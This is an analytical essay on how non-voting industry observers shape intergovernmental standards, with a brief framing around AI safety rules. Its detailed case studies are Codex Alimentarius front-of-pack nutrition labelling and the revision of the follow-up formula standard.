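# How industry observers without a vote influence intergovernmental AI safety standards

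## How a participant without a vote can influence a standard

Governments write many of their shared rules in intergovernmental bodies, which are organisations and conferences whose members are states. These rules include treaties, food standards, safety codes and political declarations. Only members (called "parties" in a treaty body) take part in the decision. Many of these bodies also admit observers, which are states or organisations that may attend and usually speak but cannot vote. Companies tend to take part as observers, often through a trade association. An industry observer is a company with observer status, or an association with that status that companies fund or that speaks for them.

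Governments have begun to negotiate texts on AI safety that concern AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies attend the meetings, speak and submit comments, but do not vote. Whether they can influence the result depends as much on procedure as on lobbying skill, because the rules of a meeting determine who sees a draft, when they see it, and whose objection can stop it.

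### Observers and delegation seats

In its general rules for UN conferences, the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 1996) welcomed the active participation of non-governmental organisations but added that it "does not entail a negotiating role". Trade associations count as non-governmental organisations under these rules. The chair may let these organisations speak briefly if the meeting consents. They may also submit papers, but these do not normally become official documents.

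Some bodies give observers broader rights. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's procedural manual of about 2005 entitled observers at the UN food standards body to receive all working papers before a session, to circulate their views in writing "without abridgement", and to join the discussion when the chair invited them. These rights also applied in the committees that prepare the Commission's drafts. To qualify, an organisation normally needed members and activities in at least three countries, which suits an association better than a single firm.

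People from industry can also sit in a member's national delegation. In *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?*, the Codex Alimentarius Commission answers that more than 160 international non-governmental organisations contribute expertise, while delegations nominated by governments take the final decisions. That is accurate, but it leaves open whom governments nominate. Under the commission's rules of procedure, each member has one representative, who may bring alternates and advisers. An alternate can speak and vote for the country, while an adviser can speak on a particular point if the delegation asks and the chair agrees. The rules do not bar company employees, and they ask members to send committee representatives who are specialists active in the field, as many people in industry are. Garton, Swinburn and Thow (2021), in *Who influences nutrition policy space using international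 trade and investment agreements?*, listed industry groups both as Codex observers and as advisers to Codex members.

For *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors*, Rietig (2011) interviewed delegates and academics around the 2009 UN climate negotiations and concluded that people who only observed had negligible influence. Joining a government delegation mattered because it gave academics access to the informal talks, the negotiating text and senior decision-makers. One researcher who was negotiating for a government said that after they made a proposal, the chair asked them how to phrase it. Academics are an imperfect stand-in for companies, since delegates trusted them as neutral. But Rietig also described business groups as "semi-insiders" because of their close links with their national delegations.

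### From proposal to adoption

Codex's procedure shows when a participant without a vote can influence a standard. A member or a committee proposes new work, and the Commission decides whether to start (step 1). The secretariat (the permanent staff) arranges for a first draft (step 2). Members and interested international organisations comment on the draft, including on how it would affect their economic interests (step 3), and a committee revises it (step 4). The Commission adopts the result as a draft standard (step 5). After a second round of comment and revision (steps 6 and 7), the Commission adopts the final text (step 8). The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts* still lists eight steps and says that a text can take several years.

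An observer can therefore comment in writing twice, speak in the committee, and propose amendments before the last step. Sometimes an outside body contributes even earlier. For cheese standards, the manual of about 2005 required the secretariat to distribute the International Dairy Federation's recommendations, so a dairy-sector association supplied the starting text.

A smaller drafting group does much of the writing and revision before the full meeting sees a text. Bodies differ on whether observers may join this group. Observers who join benefit because late changes are hard to make. Codex asks that amendments to a nearly finished standard reach governments in writing at least a month before the session. If the Commission agrees to a substantive change raised without notice, the text goes back to the committee. This is meant to protect careful work from hasty amendment, but it also protects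 whatever wording the committee settled on.

National positions become harder to change in much the same way. Rietig found that outside experts had most influence before a government had fixed its position. An Irish delegate explained that once EU governments had agreed on a common position, they had very little room to depart from it. A company that waits until the conference to make its case may be too late.

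### What consensus does to the value of a vote

Consensus is the adoption of a text without a vote because no member formally objects. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental treaties, the presiding officer judges whether consensus exists, partly from a subjective sense of the meeting. InforMEA defines a formal objection as a statement by a delegation, so an observer cannot make one. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that states can have reservations about a text and still let it through. The same guide says roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus.

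The lack of a vote matters less under this procedure. Suppose a body with 60 members is negotiating a rule that AI developers must let outside experts test a model before release, and a trade association opposes the rule. If the body decides by majority vote and every member votes, the rule needs 31 votes to pass. The association has to persuade 30 governments to vote no. If it persuades only one, the rule still passes 59 to 1.

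If the body works by consensus instead, that one government can hold up the text. The other 59 then have to choose between a weaker agreement and none, and "must allow outside testing" may become "should consider outside testing, where appropriate". The association has no vote under either procedure, but under consensus it needs only one government on its side rather than 30.

This arithmetic somewhat overstates the association's influence. Consensus makes it easy to stop or weaken a provision but hard to add one, since any other member can object. A government that objects alone also loses goodwill. Many bodies also have a fallback when consensus fails. Codex members, for example, must make every effort to reach consensus, but they can decide by a majority of votes cast if those efforts fail.

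Whether a text can go to a vote when consensus fails can matter a great deal. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, as Kimball reported in *Arms Trade Treaty Moves to UN Assembly*. More than 90 countries took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with the same three states opposed and 23 abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’*. The episode is not evidence about lobbying, but it does show that a lone government's objection can block a text under a consensus rule and be outvoted under a majority rule. A company therefore gains more from securing such an objection when consensus is required.

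### The routes of influence

An industry observer has six main ways to move a text.

- It can speak in meetings and submit written proposals. The words reach every delegation, but they enter the text only if members accept them.
- Where the body allows it, it can work in a drafting group and suggest phrasing before most members have seen a draft.
- It can supply evidence, such as test results or cost estimates. *Corporate Political Activity*, a classification of corporate strategies, describes companies paying for research, publicising the findings and then taking summaries to meetings with policy-makers.
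- Its employees can take delegation seats, if a government offers them.
- It can use the home-government route, which means persuading a state to adopt the company's position as its own. Garton and colleagues note that companies may also give governments technical expertise and money to bring trade disputes.
- It can threaten not to cooperate, by withholding data or declining to carry out what the text asks. Rietig traced the bargaining power of business in the climate talks to its money, its jobs and its role in implementing agreements.

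Companies may not need to say that they will invest elsewhere to influence officials. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) uses the term "structural power" for the influence companies have simply because officials care where they will invest.

A company needs access to the meeting to speak or help with drafting. Without registering as an observer, it can still brief officials using its own studies, fill a seat on a delegation, lobby its home government or refuse to cooperate.

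### Grading the evidence

These are opportunities for influence, but it is harder to show that a company used them successfully. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, hold that influence occurs when an organisation intentionally passes on information that alters negotiators' behaviour. In their later formulation, which Rietig adopts, the test is whether behaviour changed "from what would have occurred otherwise", a question few sources answer.

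Attendance counts are easy to collect, but they are the weakest evidence of influence. Industry may attend in large numbers and still lose. Dür points out that groups sometimes lobby to attract members or keep existing ones satisfied, and that rival lobbies can cancel each other out. In the framework that Rietig used, a group has low influence if it worked hard at a negotiation but changed neither the process nor the outcome, however many people it sent. A small presence doesn't prove weakness either. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where officials are likely to anticipate the reaction of farm lobbies before proposing any reform.

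Wording that matches a company's submission is better evidence of influence, since it concerns the text itself. But states may already have agreed with the company. If 40 of the 60 governments in the invented case disliked compulsory testing before the association wrote its letter, a voluntary rule matching the letter was likely anyway. Public opinion can also push a text towards what a company wants. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) surveyed leaders of interest groups in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. These were the leaders' own perceptions, but the finding suggests that a match doesn't prove lobbying worked. A match is stronger evidence when the phrase is distinctive, when earlier drafts and members' own proposals lacked it, and when it appeared after the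 submission.

The absence of a match can also mislead, because a group may have prevented something worse. Dür discusses an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The fund was never created, and the decisions moved to the international level, as the forum wanted. The original case study still judged the forum not particularly influential, on the grounds that it had affected only technical questions. Dür seems right to object that a group that got what it wanted had influence, even if the subject was technical.

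Internal documents and admissions are stronger evidence still, because they can reveal intent and method. *Public Meets Private*, a study of emails between Coca-Cola and the US public health agency CDC, gives an example from 2015. After the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) backed restrictions on full-sugar soft drinks, Malaspina, a former president of the food-industry-funded International Life Sciences Institute, wrote to Coca-Cola staff and academics that a famous scientist or a US government scientist should visit the director-general. The email is good evidence of an attempt to gain influence through a respectable third party, but it does not establish that WHO changed anything. *Big food and the World Health Organization* (Lauber, Rutter and Gilmore, 2021) combined internal industry documents with interviews and academic literature, and also identified attempts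 at influence, including managing coalitions and taking part in policy formulation.

The reliability of a statement about influence depends on who makes it. Dür warns that lobbyists exaggerate their success to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Officials like to claim that nobody influences them. So an official's admission that a company's objection changed the draft is more useful evidence than a lobbyist's claim of credit for the change.

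The best evidence comes from comparing the adopted text with what members would otherwise have adopted. This requires successive drafts, a record of each government's position and the order of events. In the invented case, suppose the draft required outside testing, 59 governments had accepted it, and the sixtieth supported it until the association visited its ministry. If that government then objected in the association's words, and the others gave way to save the agreement, the association's influence would be hard to deny. The comparison is still an estimate, because nobody can rerun a negotiation. Private meetings also leave gaps in the record, and Dür cautions against treating a missing link as proof that nothing happened. Because tracing the steps tends to understate influence, while matching preferences to outcomes tends to overstate it, Dür recommends combining the two methods.

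### Four questions for a safeguard

Governments have tried several ways to limit an industry's influence over a text in which it has a stake. Under a disclosure rule, participants are asked to state their employer, funder or interests, but can still take part. A firewall is stricter and excludes the industry from policymaking.

It is easiest to check whether a safeguard changed who was present. Even if it did not, the safeguard may have worked in another way, for instance by making delegates warier of a submission once they know who paid for it.

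A rule that restricts companies' participation should also be judged by whether it changed the text of the standard, because a body can exclude every company from its meetings and still adopt the same words. The grades of evidence apply equally here. If a standard is stricter after a new rule, that might be due more to a change of government in a large member state than to the rule.

Restricting observers' access may cause displacement, meaning that their influence moves to another route. An association that loses its observer badge can turn to its home government, and its staff may come back in a delegation. Rietig accepts an earlier finding that influence need not decline when access narrows, but only for groups that already have the capabilities and government contacts to get around the restriction. Large companies are likely to have both.

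Safeguards that limit industry's role may deprive a standards body of useful knowledge or legitimacy. Companies often know things about their products that regulators do not, and a ministry without specialists has to get its information from outside. A rule may also be harder to carry out if the firms that must apply it were not consulted. But industry has an interest in making these losses sound large. *Non-communicable disease governance in the era of the sustainable development goals* analysed food industry submissions to WHO consultations and found that companies invoked "good governance" to argue for a strong role in policymaking. They also opposed safeguards against conflicts of interest, which arise when a participant stands to gain from an outcome other than the one the body exists to serve. Their submissions did not mention the tobacco treaty, which excludes the tobacco industry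 from health policymaking. Anyone who claims that a safeguard drove away expertise should therefore specify which information the delegations lacked and whether they could have got it from someone with less at stake.

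## Food labels at the Codex Alimentarius

The Codex Alimentarius, or "food code", is a collection of international standards, guidelines and codes of practice for food. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and WHO created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write it, and "Codex" can mean either the code or the Commission. The Commission's members are 188 countries and the European Union. Companies can take part through trade associations with observer status, working groups that prepare drafts, and seats in national delegations. Codex is therefore a useful case for studying what an industry can achieve when it faces few barriers to participation.

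### Two purposes and many committees

Codex's mandate is to protect consumers' health and to promote fair practices in food trade. For most of its history it worked mainly on food safety and composition, where these aims conflict less and manufacturers have useful technical knowledge. The aims conflict more in nutrition, because a "high in sugar" label is meant to make people buy less of a product, whereas a limit on lead in fruit juice leaves the juice on sale. Thow, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling*, argued that this gives food companies a conflict of interest, and that the relevant expertise belongs to public health specialists rather than to industry.

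The Commission meets every year to adopt texts that specialised committees prepare. Canada hosts the Codex Committee on Food Labelling, which writes the labelling rules that apply to all foods and checks the labelling sections of other committees' standards. Between sessions, a committee can hand a draft to an electronic working group chaired by one or two countries. Observers may join these groups, so a trade association can help write the draft.

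A committee that is satisfied with its draft can recommend that the Commission skip the usual second round of comment and adopt the text as final, which is called adoption "at Step 5/8".

Codex Alimentarius' *Observers* lists 246 observers: 171 non-governmental organisations, 59 intergovernmental organisations and 16 UN bodies. Trade associations count as non-governmental, so these categories don't separate industry from its critics. Thow and colleagues counted 140 observers that represented industry and 13 that represented public interests among the 225 that Codex had in 2018.

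### Why a voluntary standard can bind

Codex texts are voluntary and can be enforced only once a country puts them into its own law, as many do. *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) notes that low- and middle-income countries often adopt Codex texts word for word.

Trade law also puts pressure on governments to follow Codex standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) recognises Codex as a standard-setting body for food, and its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers labelling. Thow and colleagues explain in a 2020 commentary that a national rule that follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a government that complains about the rule has to rebut that presumption. A country that goes beyond the standard has to justify doing so scientifically, and other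 WTO members may challenge it if it doesn't.

Suppose a country requires a "high in sugar" sign on soft drinks, and another government, whose companies export soft drinks, objects. If Codex guidelines plainly cover such signs, the presumption favors the first country. If the guidelines plainly exclude them, that country must defend the sign with its own evidence, and a small health ministry may decide that doing so isn't worth the effort. Chile, Thailand, Ecuador and Peru have all had to answer questions at the WTO about their mandatory labels. Few such complaints become formal disputes, but even the threat of one can delay or weaken a rule.

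*Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling* (Thow, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as a change from a floor to a ceiling. Codex presents its standards as a minimum that countries can exceed, but the WTO agreements make it harder to exceed them. Calling a text "guidelines" does not avoid this. According to the draft report of the Codex Committee on Food Labelling (2021), the Codex Secretary told members that the distinction between a standard and a guideline was irrelevant under WTO rules, and that the information in the text was what mattered.

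### Five years of drafting

A front-of-pack label summarises a food's nutritional quality on the main panel of the package, because many shoppers struggle with the table of nutrients on the back. The United Kingdom uses traffic-light colours, Australia uses a star rating, and Chile requires stop-sign symbols on foods that are "high in" sugar, salt or fat. The choice of design matters commercially because a star rating can make a product look better than its neighbour on the shelf, while a stop sign can only make it look worse.

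The labelling committee received three proposals in 2016. Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay submitted a paper on harmonising labels, and Costa Rica stressed the cost of differing national schemes to businesses in developing countries. The International Association of Consumer Food Organizations, a consumer observer, asked for a global standard for labels that interpret nutrition information for shoppers. Costa Rica and New Zealand proposed that Codex write guidance. Before any drafting began, the committee agreed to examine existing systems and develop high-level principles. It gave the work to an electronic working group led by Costa Rica and New Zealand.

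The consumer association also complained about the agenda, which listed the subject under "Other Business and Future Work". The association said many governments' nutrition specialists had stayed away because nothing on the agenda appeared to concern nutrition. Boatwright and colleagues found that the official report of the session left this complaint out.

The working group surveyed existing schemes in 2017, and the Commission approved the new work in July 2018. When the committee discussed a draft in Ottawa in May 2019, some delegates opposed labels like Chile's. The draft did not mention the chronic diseases, such as diabetes and heart disease, that had led health authorities to want the labels. WHO had just issued its own draft principles as input to the meeting, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Releases Draft Guidance On Labelling For Healthy Foods*. The committee sent the text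 back to the working group and finished it at an online session in September and October 2021.

The Commission adopted the guidelines that November at Step 5/8, as an annex to its older guidelines on nutrition labelling. The US Department of Agriculture's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 44th Session* (2021) listed the adoption among the results that particularly pleased the United States.

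### Who attended

Boatwright and colleagues classified everyone who attended five committee sessions, in 2016, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023, using the sessions' reports. The 2023 session took place after the Commission had adopted the guidelines, so the averages include one meeting that could not have affected the guidelines. On average, 61 countries attended, 29 of them high-income. Their delegations contained the following people.

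| Members of national delegations | Average per session | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-health ministries (agriculture, trade and others) | 128 | 59.8% |
| Industry | 34.4 | 16.1% |
| Health ministries | 29 | 13.5% |
| Others (such as embassy staff and academics) | 20.2 | 9.4% |
| Civil society | 2 | 0.9% |

So people from industry outnumbered people from health ministries inside the governments' own teams. Each delegation has one vote however many people it brings, so the way industry's seats were distributed among delegations matters more than these overall shares. On average, six countries per session, about a tenth of those present, gave industry at least half of their seats. The study lists Costa Rica, Malaysia and Mozambique as countries whose only representatives came from industry, but it does not say at which sessions. The date would be especially useful for Costa Rica, which was also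 leading the working group on the guidelines.

Over the period, Coca-Cola staff sat in the delegations of 16 countries, and staff from Abbott, which makes infant formula and other nutrition products, sat in those of 17. At the 2019 session alone, Thow and colleagues counted nine people from Coca-Cola, five of them in the delegations of Argentina, Australia, Chile, India and Mexico. A company seat in a delegation does not prove that the company wrote the delegation's position, since Chile's government had introduced the warning labels that the industry most disliked.

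The 2024 study gives industry's share of observers as 84.2% in its abstract but 63.1% in its results section, where intergovernmental organisations make up 27.8% and civil society 9.1%. The abstract may have left out intergovernmental organisations, but removing them from the results gives industry about 87%, not 84.2%. The 63.1% is the safer figure for all observers, because the shares in the results add up to 100% and it is close to the 62% that the 2018 count implies.

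Industry observers also attended more regularly than civil society observers. Seven industry organisations, including the international associations for beverages, grocery manufacturers and dairy, attended all five sessions, but no civil society organisation did. In the 2017 electronic working group, 14 of the 20 observers represented the food industry and four represented consumers or public health.

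### How influence was said to work

Attendance is weak evidence of influence, but participants can describe what it was for. Thow and colleagues interviewed 28 participants between July 2017 and April 2018: nine from international secretariats, seven from public health or consumer groups, six from universities, and six officials from national Codex contact points, the government offices that handle a country's Codex business. Every industry representative they invited declined or did not reply. The study's account of industry's methods therefore comes from officials and from people who often opposed industry, and it dates from before the committee had settled the text.

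Most interviewees regarded national delegations as the most influential participants because they make the decisions. Interviewees disagreed about what influences the delegations. All the public health interviewees considered industry strongly influential, especially when it had seats in delegations, but the contact-point officials said that industry representatives did not influence decisions. Both groups had a stake in their answers, since officials do not like to admit to outside influence and public health campaigners may prefer to blame a lost argument on lobbying.

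Interviewees gave more specific accounts of lobbying at home. One advocate for front-of-pack labels was advised to speak to health officials, while industry argued against the labels to trade and industry officials. This gave industry an advantage because Codex contact points are usually in ministries of agriculture, industry or commerce. Two interviewees from Latin America described "corrupt approaches" intended to persuade officials to block such policies. One public health interviewee observed "backroom" negotiations between industry and governments.

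Companies also had the advantage of knowing more about Codex. Four public health interviewees had seen companies tell governments that a health measure did not comply with Codex, even when the legal position was unclear. Even a false claim of this kind can persuade an official who has no trade lawyer to ask. Five public health interviewees acknowledged that people in their own field knew little about Codex. Companies also had more money, which widened the gap because a text takes years and many meetings. A health ministry has to follow dozens of food issues at once, while "industry can pick and choose", as one interviewee put it.

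Two public health interviewees said they had noticed Codex committees deliberately giving more attention to comments from non-governmental organisations because the committees were aware of the imbalance.

One interviewee attributed the choice of Codex over WHO to industry's fear of warning labels. Thow and colleagues also thought the choice looked like "forum shifting", in which powerful participants move a decision to a body that suits them. But a consumer organisation had asked Codex to act, and governments that wanted protection at the WTO also had good reason to prefer Codex, since WHO guidance does not have the same standing in trade law. The interviews show why industry would have welcomed the choice, but they do not establish that industry made it.

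### What industry asked for and what it got

Boatwright and colleagues coded 60 Codex documents to find out what each side wanted. For each argument, they recorded what the speaker named as the cause of the problem, who the speaker thought should deal with it, the solution the speaker preferred and the evidence cited. They then used these arguments to sort positions into "commercial" and "public health" interests, so the commercial list includes governments, among them Australia, New Zealand and the EU, as well as trade associations. Uruguay appears on both lists. The method describes the dispute well, but it can't show whether a government took its argument from a company.

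The most important dispute was over warning labels. In 2019, two trade associations, for juice producers and grocery manufacturers, objected to graphics or words that might "arouse or exploit fear in the consumer". The EU, 13 other members and six observers rejected stand-alone "high in" statements. Twelve countries supported warnings, and Consumers International asked Codex to include them explicitly in its definition of a front-of-pack label. The adopted guidelines neither confirm that warnings qualify nor exclude them.

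The omission was a partial success for industry, since countries with warning labels did not get an explicit endorsement to cite at the WTO. But the almost even split among governments is enough to explain it, because neither side could impose its wording under consensus. Industry deserves credit only if it persuaded some of the 14 members that objected, and the official reports did not name those members. Governments could also still use warning labels. In 2021 New Zealand, as chair of the working group, repeatedly told the committee that the guidelines had to accommodate both existing and future labelling systems.

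Industry had less success with its request that labels be "non-discriminatory". The International Dairy Federation used the term in 2017, and FoodDrinkEurope, the European food manufacturers' association, supported the request in 2019. The EU and its member states then proposed a new principle that labels "should be objective and non-discriminatory". They meant that the calculation behind a label should have a sound scientific basis. New Zealand replied that no other Codex text defined the term, and other participants pointed out that the purpose of these labels is to discriminate between foods. WHO, which also has no vote at Codex, opposed the idea too. New Zealand offered to add only "objective" to an existing principle, but supporters of the full phrase thought this was not enough, and the committee added neither word.

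This is the best test in the record of a distinctive industry request, because the same word appears first in trade associations' submissions and then in a proposal from the EU, a powerful member. It doesn't prove that the associations persuaded the EU. They asked for wording that matched existing EU rules, so the EU had its own reason to propose it. The proposal failed, and the EU recorded a reservation but let the guidelines go forward. A company that relies on a friendly government needs one that will keep objecting when others want to finish. Members sometimes do this. At the Commission session that adopted the guidelines, opponents stopped residue limits for the cattle drug zilpaterol from advancing, although the UN's expert committee had found no safety concern and the United States wanted the limits.

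The committee also decided against industry participants who wanted labelling to remain voluntary. Consumers International had answered them that companies were unlikely to volunteer for a label that discouraged people from buying their products. In 2021 the committee added a sentence to the definition stating that front-of-pack labelling can be voluntary or mandatory, in line with national legislation. Russia objected that the older guidelines treated extra nutrition information as optional, and entered a reservation. The new sentence helps countries like Chile, because a trading partner can no longer easily argue that Codex expects such labels to be voluntary.

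Other clauses are closer to what industry requested. The guidelines call for "scientifically valid consumer research", and the dairy federation had asked for labels to be "scientifically grounded". But public health researchers also want governments to test labels on shoppers, and Codex routinely appeals to science, so the similarity is weak evidence of who was responsible. The practical effect may depend on a country's budget. Some of Thow and colleagues' interviewees had worried that process requirements would heavily burden governments with few resources.

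Juice and dairy associations wanted labels to show a food's good points as well as its bad ones. The consumer association wanted to keep favourable information off unhealthy products, where a mention of fibre or vitamins can make a sugary cereal seem wholesome. In 2021 the committee refused to limit labels to nutrients that people should avoid, which was the outcome industry wanted. It said that several existing national systems already counted beneficial nutrients. It also rejected a proposal to state that labels should take account of a food's overall nutrition profile, saying that the text already covered this.

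The exclusions show that a match between an observer's request and the final text can be misleading evidence of influence. The International Special Dietary Foods Industries, whose members make products such as infant formula, argued that front-of-pack labels would discriminate against special dietary foods. The guidelines exclude infant formula, follow-up formula and foods for special medical purposes. But campaigners for breastfeeding had also asked for formula to carry no such label, because they feared that a favourable rating would help to advertise it. Canada supported exclusions for products that are the only source of nutrition for vulnerable people.

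Where their wishes differed, industry got less of what it wanted. Some companies and two member states had asked for exemptions for cereal-based baby foods, canned baby foods and weight-control products, but the guidelines left further exclusions to national governments. The guidelines also let governments decide whether to exclude sports foods, which was close to what the United States, New Zealand and the industry wanted. Canada, Kuwait and consumer groups had argued that children also consume sports foods and that these products should carry labels. Russia asked for a much longer list of exemptions, including alcohol, sugar, butter and cheese, but did not get it.

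To guard against conflicts of interest, the committee also made one small change to the principle on consumer education, requiring such education to follow government recommendations. This restricts what companies can teach under the guidelines but does not limit who may help write the guidelines.

Boatwright and colleagues conclude that arguments from high-income countries, non-health ministries and corporations disproportionately influenced the guidelines. The guidelines' clauses support a weaker conclusion. Industry had far more people at the meetings than its critics, but it failed to get a ban on warnings or a rule against discrimination, and the final text allows governments to make labels compulsory. The researchers acknowledge that the connection between their findings and the final text may seem unclear, partly because official reports often leave out who said what.

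The guidelines may be general and flexible for more than one reason. The dairy federation asked the committee in 2021 to keep the principles "high level", which suited companies that wanted to avoid strict international rules. Exporting countries had their own reasons to avoid such rules. But many of the people interviewed in 2017 and 2018 also preferred a text that was not too prescriptive. Thow and colleagues wrote in their 2020 commentary that the main public health priority was to leave national governments room to regulate, because a detailed global standard might have excluded the strongest labels. If industry had a larger influence, it was probably in 2016, when members chose general principles over the global standard that the consumer association had requested. No published record of the discussion attributes that choice to lobbying.

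In May 2026 the labelling committee considered a proposal for new work on alcohol labels. The proposal covered health warnings, statements of alcoholic strength and a ban on misleading health claims, according to *Alcohol Labelling at Codex* (2026), a briefing by Movendi International, which campaigns on alcohol policy. Members did not reach consensus, and the committee placed the proposal in an inventory of possible future work, the law firm Keller and Heckman reported. An industry that opposes a rule has no need to amend it if drafting never starts, and researchers then have no successive drafts to compare when trying to work out whether the industry helped stop it.

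## Infant formula at Codex and the limits of its safeguards

The front-of-pack guidelines consist of general principles, so it is hard to tell who won. Codex's 13-year revision of its follow-up formula standard is easier to judge, because much of the argument concerned numbers, such as grams of protein, and exact label wording.

Follow-up formula is a drink, usually based on cow's milk, that companies sell for children older than six months. WHO recommends breastfeeding until the age of two and beyond, and has long said that these drinks are unnecessary. Its 1981 International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes (the WHO marketing code) limits how companies promote formula. Follow-up formula can help sell infant formula, because a company that may not advertise infant formula can advertise a follow-up product in a near-identical tin.

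### Thirteen years of revision

Codex adopted its first standard for these drinks in 1987. In 2010 New Zealand proposed to the Codex Committee on Nutrition and Foods for Special Dietary Uses, which Germany hosts, a discussion paper on revising the standard. The committee argued over the contents mainly between 2015 and 2019. In March 2023 it settled the name, the structure and a preamble, using proposals from an electronic working group that New Zealand chaired. The Commission adopted the revised standard on 28 November 2023, according to FAO (2023).

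The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Standard for Follow-up Formula for Older Infants and Product for Young Children* (2023) has two sections. Section A covers formula for infants aged 6 to 12 months and defines it as a breast-milk substitute. Section B covers toddler drinks, for children aged one to three, and defines them only as a liquid part of a varied diet. According to a footnote, some countries regulate these drinks as breast-milk substitutes.

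The difference matters for marketing. A 2016 resolution of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, treated milks for children up to the age of three as breast-milk substitutes covered by the marketing code. The United States disagreed, and its delegation objected even to the footnote, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate on the 43rd Session* (2023).

### Companies in national delegations

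*Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, de Castro and colleagues, 2022) examined the participant lists of the committee's 11 sessions from 2009 to 2019. Of Codex's 189 members, 134 attended at least once, but only 37 attended nine or more sessions. Thirty of those 37 brought someone from a company or business association at least once. Of the 67 observer organisations, 40 (about 60%) were business associations. Only one of them, the International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), specifically represented baby food makers. ISDI had 22 member associations, and Nestlé belonged to all of them.

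The study's averages for individual delegations need careful reading. Silva and colleagues give industry's average share of Colombia's delegation as 63.9%, but they left out the sessions without an industry delegate. Colombia attended all 11 sessions. Industry's share was 50%, 33.3%, 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% in six of them and zero in the other five. The average over all 11 is 34.8%.

The same correction puts Germany ahead of France, and it makes a much bigger difference to Sudan, whose published average is based on a single session.

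| Delegation | Sessions attended | Sessions with industry delegates | Published average | Average over all sessions attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11 | 11 | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| France | 11 | 10 | 72.8% | 66.2% |
| Switzerland | 11 | 11 | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| Colombia | 11 | 6 | 63.9% | 34.8% |
| Sudan | 10 | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Even after correction, industry held most of the seats in three wealthy European delegations, including those of Switzerland and France, where Nestlé and Danone are based. Nestlé also had people in the delegations of Germany, Kenya, New Zealand and Australia, and Danone had people in those of the Netherlands, Thailand and China.

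Some people moved between observer and delegation seats. One person attended for the University of São Paulo in Brazil's delegation in 2010, then for the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), the industry-funded observer, from 2012 to 2014. The same person attended for the university again from 2015 to 2019. According to the person's CV, the ILSI membership began in 2012 and included a post as scientific coordinator of a task force on supplements and fortified food. Another person represented a Russian business union in 2016 and the Russian government from 2017 to 2019.

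Observer organisations also placed representatives in national delegations. ILSI had representatives in the Japanese and Mexican delegations. ISDI had representatives in New Zealand's delegation in 2018 and 2019, while Codex members were negotiating the standard that New Zealand had proposed revising. Silva and colleagues worked only from official documents, so they cannot show whether ISDI's representatives influenced New Zealand's position.

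Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, who later studied front-of-pack labels, examined this committee in *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (2021). They found that industry held 28.5% of the seats in national delegations between 2015 and 2019, compared with 21.9% for health ministries and 1.1% for civil society. They also report that 74 countries sent delegations in which industry had at least half the seats. The 74 is probably a count of delegations over the five sessions, because Silva and colleagues' figures show industry delegates from only 44 countries across all 11 sessions.

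### What each side won

The longest argument was over labels. Many manufacturers put a 1 on infant formula, a 2 on follow-up formula and a 3 on the toddler drink. Helen Keller International, a health charity with observer status, told the committee in 2016 that this numbering presented all three as a single range. Kenya and Tanzania reported that similar labels had led to infants drinking unsuitable products.

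Health advocates wanted the standard to prohibit "cross-promotion", WHO's term for marketing one product to the customers of another. The United States objected that the term had no Codex definition and could create barriers to trade. ISDI, the EU, Argentina and New Zealand thought a ban would make the standard too prescriptive. In 2019 Codex's labelling committee also pointed to the missing definition, and Australia proposed different wording. Eleven countries that had supported the ban then agreed to drop the term.

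Opponents of the term got it removed, but health advocates kept much of what they wanted. The adopted standard requires the labels of both products to be clearly distinguishable from infant formula labels in text, images and colours. The labels also may not refer to the other products, including by number, which appears to rule out the 1-2-3 sequence. But the clause does not mention brand names, and WHO's guidance treats near-identical brand names as a form of cross-promotion.

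This compromise is hard to connect with industry's seats. Mali and Burkina Faso had both called cross-promotion a commercial strategy, and both gave up the term in 2019, when their delegations consisted of government officials. Kenya had industry people in its delegation when it spoke against cross-promotion in 2017. Boatwright and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell who changed the governments' minds.

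The industry was divided on protein. The 1987 standard required 3.0 to 5.5 g per 100 kcal, a range that later research found too high and linked to a risk of obesity. Dairy producers defended a high maximum, while ISDI argued in 2015 that a minimum of 1.65 g was enough. Kenya and Tanzania opposed a low minimum because many of their children were already short of protein and some families watered formula down. The committee set a minimum of 1.8 g for both products and a maximum of 3.0 g for older infants, which eleven countries and one member organisation had favoured.

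National authorities can accept between 1.6 and 1.8 g in some milk-based formulas for older infants only after assessing clinical evidence. ISDI wanted to replace "clinically evaluated" with "scientifically substantiated", and Vietnam and Malaysia agreed. ISDI also suggested that manufacturers present their own assessments of local protein needs to the authorities. The International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), which campaigns against the marketing of formula, replied that assessments should be independent of manufacturers. The committee kept the clinical requirement, so a distinctive industry phrase failed despite support from members, as "non-discriminatory" had in the front-of-pack guidelines.

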